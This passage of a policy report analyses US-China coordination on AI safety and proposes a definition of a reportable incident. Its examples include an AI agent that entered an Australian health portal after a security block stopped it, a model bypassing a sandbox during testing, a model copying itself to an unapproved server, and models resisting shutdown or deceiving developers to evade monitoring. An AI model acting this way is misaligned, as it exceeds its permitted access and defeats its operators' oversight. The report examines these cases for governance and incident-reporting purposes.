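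A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told Chinese state television in early October that, as far as he knew, it already was. Five weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

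Both governments have a good reason to want a channel for explaining AI incidents to each other. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that each side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If a Chinese company's agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing could use the channel to say it was an accident before Washington decided how to respond.

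The channel depends on incident reporting inside each country, because a company has to notice an AI accident and tell its government before that government can warn another. The 1963 hotline between Moscow and Washington, to which the channel is often compared, didn't have this problem. It was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and both governments knew what their own missiles were doing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal after a security block had stopped it. According to CCTV, OpenAI found out only in August and told Australia on 10 September. Until then, a hotline between governments would have been no use. This report estimates only a 10 to 20 percent chance that China will require incident reporting by the end of 2027.

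The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Chinese officials already test chatbots at that stage, so the subject should have suited them.

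Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Michelle Ng describes them as visibly warm towards each other despite new American restrictions on AI chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Afterwards, there were three accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

| Account | What the leaders agreed | What remains open |
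|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | To communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control | How, and whether this covers military use |
| Trump | That some "joint guardrails" are necessary | What the guardrails are |
| Bessent | That humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

These accounts don't contradict each other, but they overlap very little, and none mentions the exchange on testing. Bessent's account varied within a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and let AI choose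 every target.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two powers. That is a little harsh, since the earlier commitment to human control, made in Lima, covered only nuclear weapons. But a promise that only one side has described is a poor basis for further agreements. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

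### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China made a firmer legal commitment on 6 November 2026, when the NPC Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China had proposed the organisation in July 2025. When the committee ratified the agreement, it did not yet have a domestic AI bill to review.

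The organisation may focus more on development than safety, and countries can join it without accepting limits on AI. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Few such countries have their own frontier developers, but many will use Chinese models, so the organisation could help spread Chinese tests and standards to them.

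An agreement on loss of control would be worth much less without the United States, which is unlikely to join. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Who speaks for China on AI safety?

Britain and the United States have state institutes that test frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of it. CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, though MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, the month that account appeared. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name translates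 as a research network for AI "development and safety".

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both evaluate models;
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which published the hacking tests of 15 Chinese coding models;
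- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under that ministry, which has done little work on AI safety.

The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues, who suggest it may be there to provide support services or to represent the development side.

The people involved have more influence than the association itself. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that humanity will be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on extinction risk. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, seems closely connected to the association, though its website doesn't list her.

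In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed to have the government's support, but their exact relationship with the government was unclear.

CnAISDA can arrange joint research, exchange test methods and ask its members to run a particular test, but it can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model or commit the CAC to changing the filing process. If the American institute proposed that both countries measure whether agents obey a command to stop, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory could try this on downloadable Chinese models fairly quickly. Testing an unreleased model from Moonshot or DeepSeek would require the company's consent or an order from a regulator.

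### Does Beijing really want to coordinate?

Xi has repeatedly spoken about human control of AI. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global governance framework based on consensus. He raised the subject again at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase "human control" then appeared in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

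MIRI's memo treats such statements as evidence of a real and long-standing wish to coordinate. It quotes China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. These officials hold different posts and spoke over several years, so Beijing did not invent this line for the 2026 summits. The memo came out in July, and the agreement on an incident channel two months later gives its argument some support.

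The evidence against it includes Beijing's response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in September proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" that would need Chinese cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

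But Amodei's proposal was a poor test of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, and supported export controls on advanced chips. Few governments would agree to slow down on terms meant to keep them behind. The researcher Gabriel Wagner thinks Amodei and the Chinese government agree more about the risks themselves than people assume, and points to Framework 3.0's treatment of agents and self-improving AI.

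A better argument for sceptics is that Xi gives up little by calling for global rules. As long as Trump refuses them, Xi doesn't have to impose any at home, and he can present China as the responsible power to the countries it wants as partners. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators explained the September talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race, which gives little reason to think they saw a shared danger.

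Both readings predict friendly speeches, so more speeches won't show which is right. They differ on whether Beijing would give something up to coordinate. If it really wants to coordinate, it should be willing to tell Washington about an accident at a Chinese company before the press finds out, or let foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model. There is no public example of either so far.

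For now, the evidence best fits a limited willingness to cooperate. Beijing seems to want warning of accidents and some common technical language, but it doesn't want foreigners to set the pace of its AI development. Similarly, in domestic rules, the CAC has usually dropped duties that would slow developers down and kept those that give officials control. Some people in the industry might go further. Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, who said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation.

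### What Chinese rulemaking implies for an agreement

#### Standards before treaties

Foreign negotiators who wait for a Chinese AI law may miss the stage at which a commitment is formed. On the most likely path in the forecast, TC260 writes the first official Chinese tests for frontier risks, and the CAC then uses its filing process to make companies take them. TC260's closest American counterpart is NIST, the standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Technical staff from the two bodies could agree on how to test a model's hacking ability long before diplomats agree on how to respond to the results.

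A commitment made this way is easy to withdraw. TC260 dropped its clause on weapons and self-replicating AI within three months, and a government that had relied on it would have received no notice. An exchange of letters promising to consult before deleting a shared test would help and would be much easier to get than a treaty.

#### Tests that change every year

If TC260 keeps revising its Safety Governance Framework every September, foreign experts who want a particular test or definition in the 2027 edition should probably reach the drafters by that spring. They could also propose it during the comment periods on the CAC's draft rules. The two countries wouldn't need a joint document, since each could publish the same test in its own.

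The same habit makes fixed treaty terms harder to negotiate. Chinese regulators are used to changing their numbers, and they have good reasons to do so for AI. For example, a treaty limit based on the compute used in original training would have missed most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking ability. One solution is to put lasting duties, such as testing models and reporting accidents, in the treaty and keep the thresholds in an annex that the parties review every year. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly lets its members tighten the schedules for chemicals it already controls without ratifying a new treaty. The drawback is that the parties may also find it easy to loosen the thresholds in such an annex.

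#### Published rules and actual practice

A treaty partner that judges a Chinese rule by its text can underestimate or overestimate how strict it is in practice. Filing turned out to be stricter than the Interim Measures suggested, while parts of the algorithm rules are too vague to enforce. Overestimating is worse, because the partner would count on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Beijing itself might not know about a breach. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, so they have a motive to protect those companies. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, some local officials under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors, and the central government eventually sent its own inspectors. Local officials could do something similar if their city's most valuable company was about to fail a safety test.

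Verification would therefore have to reach laboratories and data centres, not just ministries. China already accepts some international inspections of its civil nuclear facilities, so it could conceivably accept them for AI. But AI models would be harder to track than reactors, because a company can copy a model to another building in minutes. American companies would have to admit inspectors too, which may be as hard to arrange as access in China.

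#### What happens before release

An agreement based on China's filing requirement would apply to a model only once a company offered it to the public. Bessent's phrase "before their release" suggests a similar limit. Each country could test every public model and still know nothing about a stronger one that a developer had been using internally for six months. An agreement on loss of control would work better if events such as an escape from a test environment triggered it, whether or not the model was public.

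### Example: defining a reportable incident

The incident channel needs such a trigger. A workable definition might cover any event in which an AI system, without instructions to do so,

- gets into a computer system that its operator has not allowed it to use;
- copies itself, or its weights, to machines that its operator has not approved; or
- prevents or evades an attempt by an authorised person to stop it.

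It would apply to public, internal and unfinished models. It would exclude tests designed to provoke this behaviour, as long as nothing left the test environment.

| Event | Reportable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health data portal | Yes | It got into a system without permission |
| Kimi K3 bypasses a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute | Only if it reached something outside the test | Testers expect some attempts to escape |
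| The Hangzhou company's research model copies itself to a rented server | Yes | Internal models count |
| A chatbot's error leads the US military to suspect a merchant ship | No | People acted on a wrong answer, but the system stayed within its limits |

The last case comes from a CNN story that CCTV retells. An intelligence report written with AI wrongly claimed that a ship was carrying nuclear material, and American forces were preparing to board it when an officer checked the claim. If the ship had been Chinese, the error could have been more dangerous than most break-ins. This kind of case belongs in the planned military crisis channel, because a definition broad enough to include every serious AI error would make the loss-of-control cases hard to find.

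#### Which instruments could carry it?

On the Chinese side, the quickest option is for TC260 to add a loss-of-control category to the incident categories in its emergency guidelines for generative AI, though compliance would be voluntary. The CAC's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. But those rules may not cover a model that resists shutdown inside its developer's laboratory, since it may not damage any network. A binding duty to report such incidents would probably need a new departmental rule from the CAC and the industry ministry.

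The closest American instrument is California's SB 53, a 2025 state law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its clause on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is hurt, so it would not have covered the Australian break-in. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California may pass reports on to the federal government, which would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also publish the broader definition and ask developers to adopt it voluntarily.

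Both countries could therefore have the same voluntary definition by the end of 2027, without a new law in either. Suppose it included a voluntary deadline for developers to tell their own government within 72 hours of discovering an incident. OpenAI would then have reported the Australian break-in in August or at the very start of September. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the break-in. The American government would also have needed a way to warn Australia, because a channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't include third countries.

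#### What could each side check?

Break-ins are the easiest to check because the victim has evidence. If an American hospital traced an intrusion to a Chinese company's AI agent, Washington could ask Beijing whether the company had reported it. If the answer was repeatedly no, Washington would know that the reporting duty wasn't working.

Checks on a model's behaviour would be less equal. American testers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and try to reproduce what a report describes, but Chinese testers can't download the leading American models, whose weights are private. Beijing would have little reason to accept such checks unless American companies offered supervised access in return. The imbalance may shrink if more Chinese developers follow Alibaba, which has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed.

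Neither government could verify an incident that stayed inside the other country's laboratories. They could exchange yearly incident totals for each category, which would reveal little about any one company. But after the escapes of summer 2026, a total of zero from either country would more likely reflect poor reporting than good behaviour.

The easiest check requires no access to models. CnAISDA and the American centre could each take the same ten past incidents, decide separately which were reportable, and compare their answers. Because the Chinese term for loss of control is broad, the two lists would probably differ at first. It would be better to discover these differences in an exercise than during a call about a real break-in.
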